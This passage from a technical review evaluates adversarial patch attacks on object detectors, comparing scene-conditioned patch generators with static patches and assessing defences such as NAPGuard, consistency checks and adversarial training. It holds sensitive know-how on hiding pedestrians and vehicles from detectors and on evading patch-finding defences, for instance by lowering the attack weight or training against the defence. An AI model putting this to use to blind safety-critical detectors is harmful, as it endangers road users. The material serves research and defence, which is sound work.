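Hu and colleagues took only about 5% longer to train the generator against YOLOv5-s than to optimise a static patch, apparently T-SEA's. The times were close partly because of the training schedules, since static methods can stop much earlier, as Yan and colleagues did.

The generator makes patches 2,000 to 8,000 times faster than PGD. It takes about 2.7 milliseconds per patch in a batch of 32, whichever detector it attacks. PGD's time depends on the detector, because each of its 2,048 steps requires a forward and backward pass through it. With batches of 32 images, PGD took 5.5 seconds per patch on YOLOv8-n, 9.0 on YOLOv5-s, 14.1 on YOLOv5-m and 22.0 on YOLOv3-m. Making a new patch for each of the 25,000 placements in the COCO test would take PGD about 63 hours on YOLOv5-s and more than six days on YOLOv3-m, while the generator would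 need little more than a minute.

The generator's speed is useful for testing detectors even if nobody displays its patches on a screen in the street. It could make a new attack for every image in a large test set, which would take days with PGD. A static patch takes even less computation, but it would test the detector against only one pattern.

The adjustable attack weight is another advantage, since a static method needs a new optimisation for each level of visibility. The table shows how much weaker the attack is on COCO when the weight is lowered from 1 to 0.8.

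| Detector | AP50 at λ = 1 | AP50 at λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3-m | 6.2% | 11.6% |
| YOLOv5-s | 14.9% | 22.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | 26.3% | 38.3% |

It is hard to judge how much less visible the generated patches are, because the benchmark measures visibility with SSIM and LPIPS over the whole picture, and a patch that covers about 1% of it hardly changes either score. In the Faster R-CNN test on COCO, plain noise had an SSIM of 0.9891, the GAN patch 0.9900 and the generator 0.9911, where 1 means that nothing changed. By this measure, the generator changed the picture about a fifth less than noise did. At λ = 1, a generator trained against YOLOv5-s scored about as low as noise. On Inria, the GAN patch was slightly less visible than the generator's by both measures. Hu and colleagues call the visibility comparable, which seems right, but the scores don't show whether a passer-by would notice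 any of these patches.

### Are the static patches at their best?

Static patches score far worse in this benchmark than in the papers that introduced them. T-SEA can be compared this way on Inria because three groups have tested it there against YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN with white-box access. The scores are AP under attack, and the first two columns repeat figures from the TriPatch comparison.

| Victim detector | Huang and colleagues | Yan and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
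|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 5.76% | 14.17% | 77.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | 3.08% | 31.16% | 60.1% |

The first two groups count the detections on clean images as 100%. On that scale, the scores in the last column would rise further, to about 83% and 64%. The stricter confidence cut-off that Hu and colleagues use can't explain the gap either, because ignoring boxes with a confidence below 50% can only lower AP, which makes an attack look stronger.

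Patch size probably explains much of the generator's lead over static patches. Testing small patches is reasonable, because an attacker would prefer one, but patch size also limits how much a generator can improve on a static patch. In Huang and colleagues' own figures, a T-SEA patch leaves five detectors at between 1% and 6% on Inria, so no generator could improve on it by more than six points at that size. The generator's lead was found with small patches, and a benchmark with several sizes would show where it begins.

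Size can't be the whole explanation. The collapsed generator's patches were the same small size as T-SEA's, yet they left YOLOv3-m at 8.2% on COCO, compared with 67.9% for T-SEA. Unless that generator was in fact adapting to the scene, the static patches in the benchmark were much weaker than the best possible static patches of this size.

The choice of baselines may be one reason, since each static method is designed for something besides strength against a known detector. T-SEA randomly alters the detector during optimisation so that the patch transfers to others, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this may weaken the patch. To keep the comparison consistent, they also used T-SEA's altered detectors in their own framework, except for YOLOv8, which T-SEA didn't support. The GAN patch gives up some strength to look natural. CAP is designed to withstand camera processing, which this benchmark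 doesn't simulate.

A static patch optimised pixel by pixel with the generator's loss, photographs and random transformations would have been a more informative baseline than the collapsed generator. It would estimate the best single patch directly, whereas the collapsed generator approximates it only roughly. The procedure of Thys and colleagues could produce such a patch with a different loss and a longer run.

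Hu and colleagues ran the GAN patch in their own pipeline with their own attack loss to strengthen it, and they kept T-SEA in its original framework because its tuned augmentation worked better there. They evaluated all methods with the same distribution of patch placements. But they tuned their own method over many experiments, while they used default settings for the GAN patch and only slightly adjusted the transformations for T-SEA.

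The choice of detectors also limits these results. Faster R-CNN dates from 2015, YOLOv3 from 2018, YOLOv5 from 2020, and YOLOv8 and RT-DETR from 2023. Older detectors weren't consistently weaker, since Faster R-CNN resisted the generator better than YOLOv3-m and YOLOv5-s did. Even so, results on these six models don't establish how well a generator would work against the detectors that manufacturers install in 2026.

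### Later benchmarks leave generators out

No other group seems to have published a replication of this comparison, and the newer benchmarks don't include one. In April 2026, Yan and colleagues compared TriPatch with baselines that include T-SEA, the GAN patch and CAP, but no scene-conditioned generator. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) evaluates defences on a large set of patches, all of them universal. *AdvScene* excludes displays that vary over time from its threat model.

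In the first two benchmarks, a patch is a picture that anybody can download and paste. Adding a generator would require an observation for every test image, and the organisers would have to decide how much each observation reveals. Giving the generator the victim's exact image would overstate its effectiveness. *AdvScene* could handle this more naturally because it reconstructs a scene from clean photographs taken from several viewpoints. Testers could render the attacker's view from one position and the victim's from another, then test a generated patch and a static one from the same positions.

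## Evidence from simulation and the physical world

In the digital benchmark, the scoring program pastes the patch into the photograph, so the detector receives nearly the colours the generator chose. On the street, a screen displays the patch and someone else's camera records it, and both can change the colours before they reach the detector.

### What changes between the generator and the detector

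Hu and colleagues simulate the first change, in colour, by shifting brightness by up to 0.05 and saturation and contrast by up to 0.1, and by adding random noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.02. These adjustments are small, and none reproduces reflections or the colours of a particular screen, both of which weakened the switched patterns described earlier.

The victim's camera also rarely faces the screen squarely. A flat screen appears at 87% of its full width when turned by 30 degrees and at 50% when turned by 60 degrees. The main benchmark has no such tilt, and the hardest setting that Hu and colleagues simulate has at most 30 degrees.

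Delay probably does more harm when the light or background changes suddenly than when the viewing angle changes. For example, a person might stand three metres to the side of a car's path, with a screen facing the traffic, as the car approaches at 50 km/h. During the 61 milliseconds estimated earlier for an ordinary camera and display, the angle between the screen and the car's camera changes by about 0.4 degrees when the car is 20 metres away and about 5 degrees when it is 5 metres away. A generator trained with tilts of up to 30 degrees should cope with these changes.

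The remaining gap is between the attacker's view and the victim's. In the benchmark, the generator receives a distorted copy of the photograph that the detector processes. The distortions can shift the colours and framing, but they can't change the viewpoint. A camera worn on the chest would film the street in front of the wearer, while the victim's camera records the wearer and whatever is behind them. To get the kind of picture it was trained on, the generator would need a camera that films the wearer from roughly the victim's direction.

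### One scenario with a real screen

Hu and colleagues tested their generator on a physical scene, using the camera and display described earlier. The main text of their paper reports one scenario, in which the background changes. The generator's patches made the detector miss the target, but two static patches did not. They call the system a preliminary prototype.

A single scenario can show that the whole chain works at least once, which is useful because any of the steps above could have broken it. But it is weak evidence of how much better the generator is than static patches. Suppose each static patch would hide the target in 30% of such scenarios. If their failures are independent, the chance that both fail in one randomly chosen scenario is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, so the observed result would be unremarkable. The chance that one of them fails in ten different scenarios would be under 3%,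 so if that had happened, 30% would no longer be a believable success rate. More frames from the same scenario wouldn't help much, because neighbouring frames show nearly the same thing.

As in the digital benchmark, the generator may have outperformed the static patch because it adapted to the background or simply because it produced a better pattern. Freezing the display on one generated patch while the background changes would distinguish between these explanations and require no extra equipment.

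### Does the generator need to know where its patch is?

A real attacker knows only roughly where the screen will appear in the victim's picture. The location test described earlier simulates this by giving the generator an unrelated position, which raised the AP50 of YOLOv5-s only from 14.9% to 16.3%.

This result could mean that the generator is robust, making patches that still work when its location input is wrong, as a physical attacker needs. It could also mean that the generator hardly uses that input, in which case the test shows only that the input contributes little.

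The first reading is less impressive because the error is small. The program draws the "unrelated" position from the same range as the original, between 40% and 60% of the way across and down the person's box. For a person who fills a box 60 cm wide and 180 cm tall, two such positions differ by an average of 4 cm horizontally and 12 cm vertically. The patch is about 23 cm wide, so the wrong position usually overlaps much of the right one. An attacker with a screen fixed to the chest would know its position on the body about that accurately anyway.

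The second reading can't be entirely right either, because a network that ignored its location input would not have lost anything. Its loss of 1.4 points is about a fifth of the full generator's 7.9-point lead over the collapsed one on this detector. With tilts of up to 30 degrees, wrong locations worsened the score by 4.1 points, from 19.9% to 24.0%, which is about a third of the full generator's 11.8-point lead in that setting. The larger loss makes sense because the location mask then also shows how the patch is tilted, and an unrelated mask gets that wrong too. But an attacker will often not know the tilt towards the victim's camera, so 24.0% is probably the more realistic score.

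Retraining the generator without the mask would show how much that input contributes. If AP50 stayed near 14.9%, the input would be unnecessary within this range of positions. If it rose well above 16.3%, even a rough position would be useful.

### A static patch that wins in 3D

The strongest evidence against a general advantage for generators comes from Hu and colleagues' own comparison of their generator with *AdvReal*, the static method that optimises a pattern both as a flat patch and as a texture on a 3D mesh. The table gives the attack success rate.

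| Test | AdvReal (static) | Generator |
|---|---|---|
| Rendered in 3D | 98.27% | 93.29% (trained with 3D rotation) |
| Small patches pasted in 2D | 28.73% | 67.35% |

In the 3D test, the static patch left 1.7% of the targets detected and the generator left 6.7%. In the 2D test, the generator succeeded more than twice as often as the static patch. Each method did better under the conditions closest to its own training. The static patch, *AdvReal*, had been optimised with 3D rendering and on nuScenes, the driving dataset also used in the 3D test. The generator had trained on small flat patches in everyday photographs.

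Rotating a flat patch in three dimensions only partly substitutes for rendering it on a mesh. Rotation imitates a stiff board turning, whereas a mesh can also curve around a body and show different lighting across its surface. Hu and colleagues leave flexible materials, among other problems, for later work.

The test changes both the rendering and the photographs, so it can't show which change made the generator lose its lead. Both success rates in the 3D test are above 90%, which leaves little room for improvement. Still, a generator trained on the right data might close a gap of five points. Testing this would require training one inside the 3D renderer on nuScenes.

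An attacker or tester should train a patch for the place where it will be used, which can matter more than whether the patch changes. On these figures, an attacker who knows the target will be a person in a printed shirt, seen from a car, would do better with *AdvReal* and wouldn't need a screen.

### Is a 1% change to a car's paint physical?

Hu and colleagues also tested their method in the CARLA driving simulator. Here the generator produces a faint change to a vehicle's texture instead of a patch, limited to 1% or 5% of the colour range at any point. They compare it with AdvGAN, the earlier generator of small image changes. In one setting, the attacker's and victim's cameras have the same view. In the other, the victim's camera is on the other side, so the generator's view of the scene actually differs from the victim's. The table gives AP50.

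| Vehicle texture | Same view | Different view |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 43.23% | 51.08% |
| Unchanged, simulated rain and snow | 35.35% | 44.35% |
| AdvGAN, 1% | 29.67% | 34.30% |
| Generator, 1% | 5.35% | 3.31% |
| Generator, 1%, simulated rain and snow | 1.56% | 3.95% |

At 5%, both methods reduced AP50 to almost zero. At 1%, the generator was far stronger than AdvGAN and did better from the other side than from the same view. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the changes of view during training, which may have made the generator generalise better. This result is the best available sign that a generator can work from a different view of the scene.

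However, the detector reached an AP50 of only 43% to 51% on unchanged vehicles, so the cars in these pictures were already hard to detect and perhaps easy to hide. The CARLA test also compared only two generators and included no static texture, so it can't show whether a changing texture beats a fixed one. In the same simulator, the fixed camouflage by Liang and colleagues, described earlier, lowered a detector's AP from 90% to about 2%, although its colours were unrestricted and the detector was different.

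Whether the CARLA test counts as a physical test depends on the definition. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of adversarial attacks, defines physically realizable attacks as ones that stay effective when a camera captures them and that account for lighting, viewing angle, printing limits and surroundings. The CARLA test covers viewing angle and, in a simple form, weather. It doesn't cover printing or display, because the simulator gives the car exactly the colours the generator requests.

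That omission is serious because a limit of 1% allows a change of only about 2.5 levels on the usual scale of 256 levels per colour. The noise that Hu and colleagues add in their own patch tests can have a standard deviation twice as large, and their brightness shifts are up to five times as large. This alone doesn't rule the attack out. Random noise differs from pixel to pixel, so a detector that combines many pixels can average it away, and a uniform brightness shift leaves the pattern in place. The attack also survived the rain and snow, which altered the picture much more than the attack did. Errors in paint or on a screen are a harder problem because they depend on the colour itself and don't average out. If a screen showed one shade two levels too dark and another two levels too bright, the errors would be about as large as the entire attack.

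It seems more accurate to call this a digital attack from realistic viewpoints. Hu and colleagues mention colour-changing materials and real-time holography as future ways to display generated camouflage, but didn't test either.

### Mapping where a fixed patch works

A test on one street shows what happens there, and a simulator shows what happens in a place that doesn't exist. *AdvScene*, from May 2026, combines the two. It reconstructs a real place from photographs with 3D Gaussian splatting, adds a patch to the reconstruction, and renders what a camera would see from many positions. Its result is a map of the conditions under which the patch works, which the paper calls the operational envelope:

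$$\mathcal{E}(p)=\{\theta\in\Theta \mid S(\theta,p)=1\}$$

Here $\theta$ describes a camera's orientation, position relative to the target and lens settings, $\Theta$ is the set of all cameras considered, and $S$ is 1 if patch $p$ succeeds for that camera and 0 if it doesn't.

Putting the patch into the scene is difficult because an existing attack method optimises it for a single viewpoint, the anchor view, which leaves only one picture of the attacked scene to copy. Many arrangements of coloured blobs would match that picture, including a layer that floats in front of the object and looks wrong from anywhere else. The program therefore recolours the blobs that already form the object's surface, adds new ones for fine detail, and keeps the new ones close to a plane fitted to the surface. It also penalises changes outside the patch, both in the anchor view and in several others.

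To check the result, the researchers printed patches for seven objects, including a stop sign and a laptop, took about 305 pictures of each object, and rendered the reconstruction from the same camera positions. They also tried the usual shortcut of reshaping the flat patch for each view and pasting it over a clean picture. The table gives success rates.

| Distance | Viewing angle | Real photographs | Pasted patch | *AdvScene* |
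|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30.2% | 57.7% | 31.7% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1 to 3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| 1 to 3 m | 15° to 45° | 49.0% | 47.2% | 53.4% |
| 1 to 3 m | Over 45° | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
| Over 3 m | 15° to 45° | 20.2% | 8.3% | 34.8% |
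| All | All | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

The third row shows that benchmarks that paste patches into photographs can overstate how well the patches work. The printed patches almost never worked when seen from close by and far to the side, but the pasted ones appeared to work 60% of the time. The paper's explanation is that a pasted patch keeps too much of its frontal appearance.

The paper reports 99.3% agreement between its renderings and the photographs. That figure is 100 minus the difference between 45.3 and 46.0, so errors in opposite directions cancel. Averaged over the eight rows, agreement is about 94% for the renderings and 81% for pasted patches. The renderings are therefore less accurate than the headline figure suggests, but their advantage over pasted patches is larger. Even when the success rates are equal, different pictures may have succeeded.

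Beyond three metres, the renderings overestimated success by 15 to 17 points. The paper therefore bases its main conclusions on near and medium distances, but a car usually detects a road sign or a pedestrian from further away. The check also used an image classifier, and the patches were designed to make it output a particular wrong label. The results for detectors come from renderings alone.

The paper maps how well patches work in 59 scenes of everyday objects and 28 driving scenes with road signs, using 2,457 views per scene. Success was highest near the anchor view and usually fell as the camera moved away. In the driving scenes, the maps were lopsided because a car passes a roadside sign on one side only, and the two detectors, YOLOv8 and the transformer-based RT-DETR, failed to detect the target under different conditions. Larger patches worked more often but still failed at unfavourable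 distances and angles.

The paper also supports the lesson from the 3D comparison. For targeted attacks on classifiers, patches optimised without random transformations worked almost only near the anchor view. Mild transformations, with rotations of up to 5 degrees and size changes of 5%, helped a little, and strong ones considerably widened the range of views at which the patches worked. The gains came from geometric transformations, while blur and camera noise alone had almost no effect. However, the renderings vary mostly in geometry, so this test could hardly show a benefit from other transformations.

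Hu and colleagues usually rotate the patch by up to 9 degrees and vary its width by about 10%. This is closer to the mild variant of *AdvScene* than to its default, which rotates by up to 20 degrees and scales from 0.7 to 1.25. But their generator trains on about 60,000 people photographed from many directions, whereas each fixed patch here was optimised from one view of one scene. The fixed patches are therefore weaker stand-ins for the static patches in the benchmark, and their narrow envelopes may understate what a well-trained static patch can do.

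### What a map for changing patches would need

*AdvScene* leaves out displays that vary over time, so nobody has yet mapped a generator this way. A fixed patch's map is nevertheless a useful starting point, because it shows where a generator has any room to improve. Let $p^{*}$ be the best static patch. The conditions in which a better choice of pattern could help are

$$\bigcup_{p}\mathcal{E}(p)\;\setminus\;\mathcal{E}(p^{*})$$

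that is, those where some patch works and $p^{*}$ doesn't. One could estimate this region by optimising a separate patch for every rendered view. If a sign is so far away that even a patch made for that exact view fails, a generator can't succeed there either. If a tailored patch works from the side and the static one doesn't, the generator has something to gain.

The earlier suggestion of rendering the attacker's view $o(t)$ separately from the victim's needs one addition, the passage of time. At moment $t$, the patch on the screen would be

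$$p(t)=G\big(o(t-d)\big)$$

where $d$ is the delay of the whole system, camera and display included. A test could then vary $d$ and find out how much delay the attack tolerates. The attacker's view would also have to contain the previous patch.

The program would also have to change the patch with little computation. At present it runs a new optimisation to attach each patch to the scene, which is impractical at many patches per second. It could instead attach a blank screen once and then change only the screen's colours. Those colours would have to come from measurements of a real display at several angles and in different light, because a screen emits light while a printed patch reflects it.

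Reconstructed scenes would need to vary more over time to test a real-time generator. A reconstruction keeps the lighting of its source photographs, and current ones are mostly static, so a generator would have little to respond to. Moving the target through a reconstructed street would at least change the background. Changing the light would require photographs of the same place under different conditions.

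Finally, the comparison needs the best static patch, shown on the same simulated screen along the same path. It also needs the controls proposed earlier, which show one generated patch throughout or show each scene with a patch generated for a different scene. A smaller set of real recordings, made with a detector at distances beyond three metres, would then be needed to confirm the map.

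## Defending detectors against patches that change

A defender can photograph a static patch and train a detector to recognise it. This is much less useful against a scene-conditioned generator, which produces a different patch for the next scene. Most defences date from when patches were static, and *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, which compares 11 of them against 13 attacks, uses only universal patterns. Researchers have also studied defences for detectors less than those for classifiers. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) lists ten earlier surveys, only one of which covers object detection.

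A defence built with static patches in mind may still work against changing ones. That depends on what it relies on.

| Defence | What it relies on | Must the pattern stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for rough texture | Patches vary more from pixel to pixel than their surroundings | No, but it must be rough |
| Trained patch finder | New patches resemble those in the training data | No, but each must look familiar |
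| Model of clean images | Patches look unlike ordinary image content | No, but a patch that blends in may pass |
| Certified defence | Patches stay within a set size and number | No |
| Adversarial training | Attackers use patches like those the detector trained on | Nearly |
| Consistency check | The patch fails in some frames, cameras or sensors | No |

Certified defences come with a mathematical guarantee that covers any pattern within set limits. The guarantee should also hold for a changing patch, since each frame contains only one pattern. However, it depends on a strict assumption about the size and number of patches. Lee, Na and colleagues (2025) write in *IPG* that such methods also usually need a lot of computation, because they often have to evaluate worst-case bounds.

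### Finding the patch and masking it

The other defences that preprocess the image try to locate the patch and then remove it. Local gradient smoothing looks for areas where the pixels vary unusually sharply and smooths them. Attackers already avoid such areas, even without this defence in mind, because the total variation term that makes a patch printable also makes it smoother. Hu and colleagues also train their generator with this term.

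Other methods look for content that doesn't belong in an ordinary picture. *I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents one of these, NutNet, as a real-time defence against diverse patches. Under the benchmark's attacks, 11 undefended detectors had a mean AP of 30.7%. NutNet raised this to 76.5%, the patch remover PAD to 76.1% and the patch finder NAPGuard to 75.9%. Their worst results on any detector differ more, at 55.8%, 41.0% and 46.9% respectively. PAD also needs about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for a car.

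NAPGuard located patches most accurately in this benchmark, but NutNet left the lowest attack success rate despite being only average at locating them. Accuracy at locating patches is therefore an imperfect guide to how well a defense protects people. A rough mask may be enough if it destroys the part of the pattern that fools the detector.

Existing defences already have trouble with static patches in unfamiliar images. Cao and colleagues tested NAPGuard on patches optimised against YOLOv2. It detected them with an AP50 of 99.5% on Inria, but between 42.9% and 58.2% on four other datasets, where it often drew the box too small or missed the patch. PAD sometimes mistook buildings behind pedestrians for patches. Cao and colleagues attribute the good Inria results to training on Inria and conclude that both defences do poorly with small objects.

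An attacker can also include the defence in the optimisation. Such adaptive attacks substantially bypassed the defences in the benchmark, although defences that used complex or randomised models, or relied on properties that all patches share, held up better. An attacker could train a generator in the same way, with the patch finder's confidence as an extra term in the loss.

### NAPGuard against generated patches

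Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *NAPGuard*, trained an object detector to find adversarial patches, including ones that look like ordinary pictures. During training, *NAPGuard* aligns the features that make patches effective as attacks, and during use it suppresses those that make them look natural. Wu and colleagues report that it improves AP50 on natural-looking patches by an average of 60.24% over earlier methods.

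Hu and colleagues ran what appears to be the only direct test of a defence against a scene-conditioned generator. Two of them also worked on NAPGuard, the defence they tested. They pasted patches into COCO photographs and scored both the person detector and NAPGuard. Their text gives NAPGuard's AP50 as 0.9534 for patches at full attack weight (λ = 1), alongside the static scores for YOLOv5-s, but that number isn't in their table, which gives 0.8307 instead. The scores below follow the table.

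| Patch | YOLOv5-s: people | YOLOv5-s: patches | Missed by both | YOLOv8-n: people | YOLOv8-n: patches | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN patch | 0.40 | 0.66 | 20% | 0.71 | 0.98 | 1% |
| T-SEA | 0.48 | 0.71 | 15% | 0.60 | 0.98 | 1% |
| Generator, λ = 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 19% | 0.59 | 0.20 | 33% |
| Generator, λ = 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 16% | 0.47 | 0.32 | 36% |
| Generator, λ = 1 | 0.15 | 0.83 | 14% | 0.26 | 0.66 | 25% |

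The columns for people and patches give AP50. "Missed by both" is a rough estimate that doesn't appear in the paper. It is the share of people missed times the share of patches missed, taking each share as 1 − AP50 and assuming that the two detectors fail independently. For the generator at λ = 1 against YOLOv8-n, that gives 0.74 × 0.34, or 25%. The true shares will differ, partly because both detectors probably do worse on the same small figures.

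At full strength, the generator's patches for YOLOv5-s hide more people than static patches do, but NAPGuard also detects the generated patches more often. The share that escapes both detectors is about the same for both kinds of patch.

Patches aimed at YOLOv8-n give a very different result. At λ = 0.5, the generator's attack is about as strong as T-SEA's, yet NAPGuard's score falls from 0.98 to 0.20. By the rough estimate, an attacker who expects a patch finder would do better with a weight of 0.6 than with full strength. The patches evade NAPGuard even though it played no part in the generator's training.

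The test doesn't isolate the effect of a changing pattern on a patch finder. NAPGuard finds more of the generated patches as λ rises, for both detectors, so blending into the background probably explains much of the evasion. The test also includes only four static patterns, each pasted into many photographs. That is too few to show how NAPGuard usually performs against static patches, because its scores vary widely between patterns, from 0.71 on one T-SEA patch to 0.98 on another.

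### Checking frames, cameras and sensors against each other

A consistency check ignores the patch's pattern and compares the detector's output with other evidence. None of the 11 defences in the benchmark works this way, so what follows is inferred from how patches behave rather than from measured results.

The simplest defence compares frames. A pedestrian can't vanish in the 40 milliseconds between two frames, so a tracker can keep somebody on its list for a while after the detector loses them. If a patch hid its wearer in 90% of frames, independently from frame to frame, it would hide them in ten consecutive frames only $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, of the time. Real failures come in runs because neighbouring frames show nearly the same view, so the actual chance would be higher. The maps in *AdvScene* still make a static patch look vulnerable to this defence, since an approaching car passes through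 distances and angles at which the patch stops working.

A generator could close some of those gaps by changing the patch as the view changes, which would give the tracker less information. But visible changes could also reveal the patch, because a shirt doesn't normally change colours from one frame to the next and software could look for surfaces that do. This check would catch only changing patches, would mistake advertising screens for them, and would miss a generator whose output barely changes while the scene stays the same. Hu and colleagues score their benchmark on single images, so it can't show which effect is larger.

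Comparing cameras helps if they see the patch from sufficiently different angles. The printed patches photographed for *AdvScene* almost never worked from close by and far to the side. But two cameras mounted 1.5 metres apart on a car see a pedestrian 20 metres ahead at angles that differ by only about 4 degrees. The difference grows to about 27 degrees at 3 metres, by which point the car should have braked long ago. Comparison would help more with surveillance cameras on opposite corners of a square. Even there, a different angle may not be enough, since the generated vehicle textures in the CARLA simulator also worked from the other side of the car.

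A different kind of sensor seems the most promising defence, because a pattern of colours on a person's chest doesn't change the distance that a laser scanner measures. This should hold whether the visible patch is fixed or changing. The infrared patches by Chen and colleagues show that attackers can also target heat cameras and switch patterns there. The system also needs a rule for when its sensors disagree. If it brakes whenever any one sensor reports a person, it will also brake for every sensor's false alarms.

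### Why adversarial training needs many patches

All these methods leave the detector as it is. Adversarial training changes it, by pasting patches into the training photographs and keeping the correct boxes as the target. Let $\phi$ stand for the detector's weights, $y$ for the correct boxes and $L_{train}$ for the detector's ordinary training loss. Ideally, training would solve

$$\min_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[L_{train}(f_{\phi}(x\oplus(p,t)),\,y)\big]\Big]$$

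so that the detector learns from the worst patch for each photograph. The cost is prohibitive. COCO has about 117,000 training photographs, and at nine seconds each, the time PGD took against YOLOv5-s, a single pass through them would take 12 days. Training usually needs many passes, and every update to the weights makes the earlier patches slightly out of date.

Researchers usually prepare a few static patches and paste them at random into training images, so the detector may learn to resist little beyond those few. Lee and colleagues add that patches optimised on a whole dataset tend to converge to similar patterns, so making more of them this way adds limited variety. Public collections could help, but according to *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), few benchmark patch datasets exist and several groups have had to build their own. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*,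 training on a more varied collection of 94 patches improved existing defences by an average of 15.09% in AP50.

Incremental Patch Generation, the method of Lee and colleagues, produces such variety with less computation. The usual procedure optimises one patch on all 23,453 photographs available to the defender. Their program instead optimises a patch for 200 passes on a random sample of about 550 photographs, in which each photograph has the same chance of inclusion. It then draws a new sample, resets the learning rate and continues from the existing patch, producing one patch per sample.

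The usual method took 49.4 hours to make one patch with an attack success rate of 66.9%. The paper's method took 112.6 hours to make 25 patches with an average success rate of 60.0%, which the paper reports as 11.1 times more efficient (11.0 without rounding). Using samples of 250 photographs cut the total to 52.3 hours and lowered the success rate only to 57.9%. To show that the patches vary, the paper maps their effects on the detector's features in two dimensions, where they spread more widely. This is weak evidence, because such maps distort distances and 25 patches would probably spread further than one in any case.

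They then trained a large YOLOv5 model on 50 of these patches, with clean photographs as half of the data. The last column of the table shows the results of rerunning the attack on the hardened detector.

| Measure | Ordinary detector | Hardened, patches from training | Hardened, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, random noise | 52.5% | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| Attack success rate, adversarial patches | 62.1% | 16.2% | 58.8% |
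| AP with adversarial patches | 26.3% | 75.5% | 30.0% |
| AP on clean photographs | 47.0% | 46.8% | 46.8% |

AP here is averaged over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Lee and colleagues conclude that their training significantly improves the model's inherent robustness, which seems right for noise and for the patches in the training set. Against an attacker who optimises a new patch for the hardened model, the gain is 3.3 points.

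The 75.5% is also suspicious because the same detector scores 46.8% on clean photographs, and a patch should not make detection more accurate. The detector may have learned that a patch indicates an object, which would help on patches like those in training and fail on others. Its precision on clean photographs fell from 74.4% to 70.9%, which is loosely consistent with this explanation. Alternatively, the patched test images may have overlapped with the training data.

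### Training attack and defence in turns

A new patch that attacks a hardened detector can be used for the next round of training. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (Bayer, Becker and colleagues, 2026) repeats this process several times with the detector YOLOv10b. A first-order patch attacks the ordinary detector, and training on that patch produces a first-order detector. A second-order patch attacks the first-order detector, and so on up to fifth-order detectors and sixth-order patches.

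During hardening, each person in a COCO photograph had a 25% chance of receiving a patch. Bayer and colleagues warn that too high a chance would teach the detector that the patch is part of a person, so they also placed patches at random positions in the image during testing. Clean AP fell by at most about 0.01. They measured the damage from a patch as the drop below the same detector's AP with plain grey patches. That baseline AP was 0.52 for the ordinary detector and 0.54 for some of the hardened ones. For each order, they tested four patches that the detectors had not trained on.

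The researchers compared four designs. The attacker made either one or three new patches per round, and the detector trained on either the latest patches or all patches so far.

| New patches per round | Detector trains on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Latest only | Little protection; patches cost 0.10 AP on average and up to 0.16 |
| 3 | Latest only | Better, but each detector resists the previous round's patches less well than its predecessor did |
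| 1 | All so far | That forgetting disappears |
| 3 | All so far | Similar, with a higher AP overall |

Patches from later rounds reduced the detector's performance more on average than first-order patches, and hardening only partly restored it. Bayer and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone is "not sufficient". They also tested the patches on 21 unhardened detectors from YOLOv9 to YOLOv12. In the designs that used all earlier patches, patches from later rounds tended to transfer better, though the trend was uneven.

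The protection may be incomplete partly because the detector trained on unrotated patches at 75% to 90% of the shorter side of a person's box, while the main test used 50%. Bayer and colleagues list this mismatch among their caveats. They also report that one patch took about 3.5 hours to make on a fast graphics card, so a round with three training patches and four test patches needs about a day for the patches alone. They see no quick way to speed this up.

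In this study, a detector trained only on the latest three patches lost some of its resistance to those just before them. This forgetting is probably the most useful result for defending against a generator. The study's patches were all static, but a generator can produce a new pattern for every scene, so a detector would have to stay resistant to far more variety.

### Generators as a source of test and training data

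Lee and colleagues argue that making a new patch at every training step is impractical for detectors, because a patch can go in so many places relative to the objects. A trained generator avoids most of that computation. At 2.7 milliseconds per patch, it could make a new patch for each of COCO's 117,000 photographs in about five minutes. Hu and colleagues propose using their generator this way, for both test and training data.

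There is already a fairly good case for testing detectors with the generator, because it found weaknesses in several detectors that the static patches in the same benchmark missed. The choice of training detector matters when the test data is meant for many detectors. The generator's patches transferred better than the static ones by 18.4 points of attack success rate when trained against RT-DETR-L, but T-SEA's patches transferred better than the generator's by 6.2 points when the training detector was the small YOLOv5-s.

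It is unclear whether training on a generator's patches hardens a detector. Hu and colleagues write that adversarial training could in principle defend against their attack, but they leave it as an open problem and report no hardened detector. The studies by Lee, Bayer and their colleagues use static patches. The closest precedent is Vax-a-Net, a 2020 method that Lee and colleagues describe. It trains an image classifier to resist patches while a GAN makes them, but a classifier doesn't have to predict bounding boxes.

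For a detector, the same idea would put a generator $G$ in place of the search for the worst patch:

$$\min_{\phi}\;\max_{G}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,t,o}\big[L_{train}(f_{\phi}(x\oplus(G(o),t)),\,y)\big]$$

Training the generator and detector together could fail in familiar ways. If the generator collapsed to a single pattern, the detector would in effect train on one static patch. Hu and colleagues concede that, even with the residual task, the patterns their generators found for other detectors were not diverse. The detector could also forget earlier patterns as the generator changed. To counter this, the training program might keep old copies of the generator and sample from them, much as Bayer and colleagues kept old patches.

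A convincing test would have to attack the hardened detector again with a newly trained generator, a newly optimised static patch and PGD, and include decoy patches away from people. Lee and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 16.2% with patches from their own training set, but a new attack fooled the same detector 58.8% of the time.
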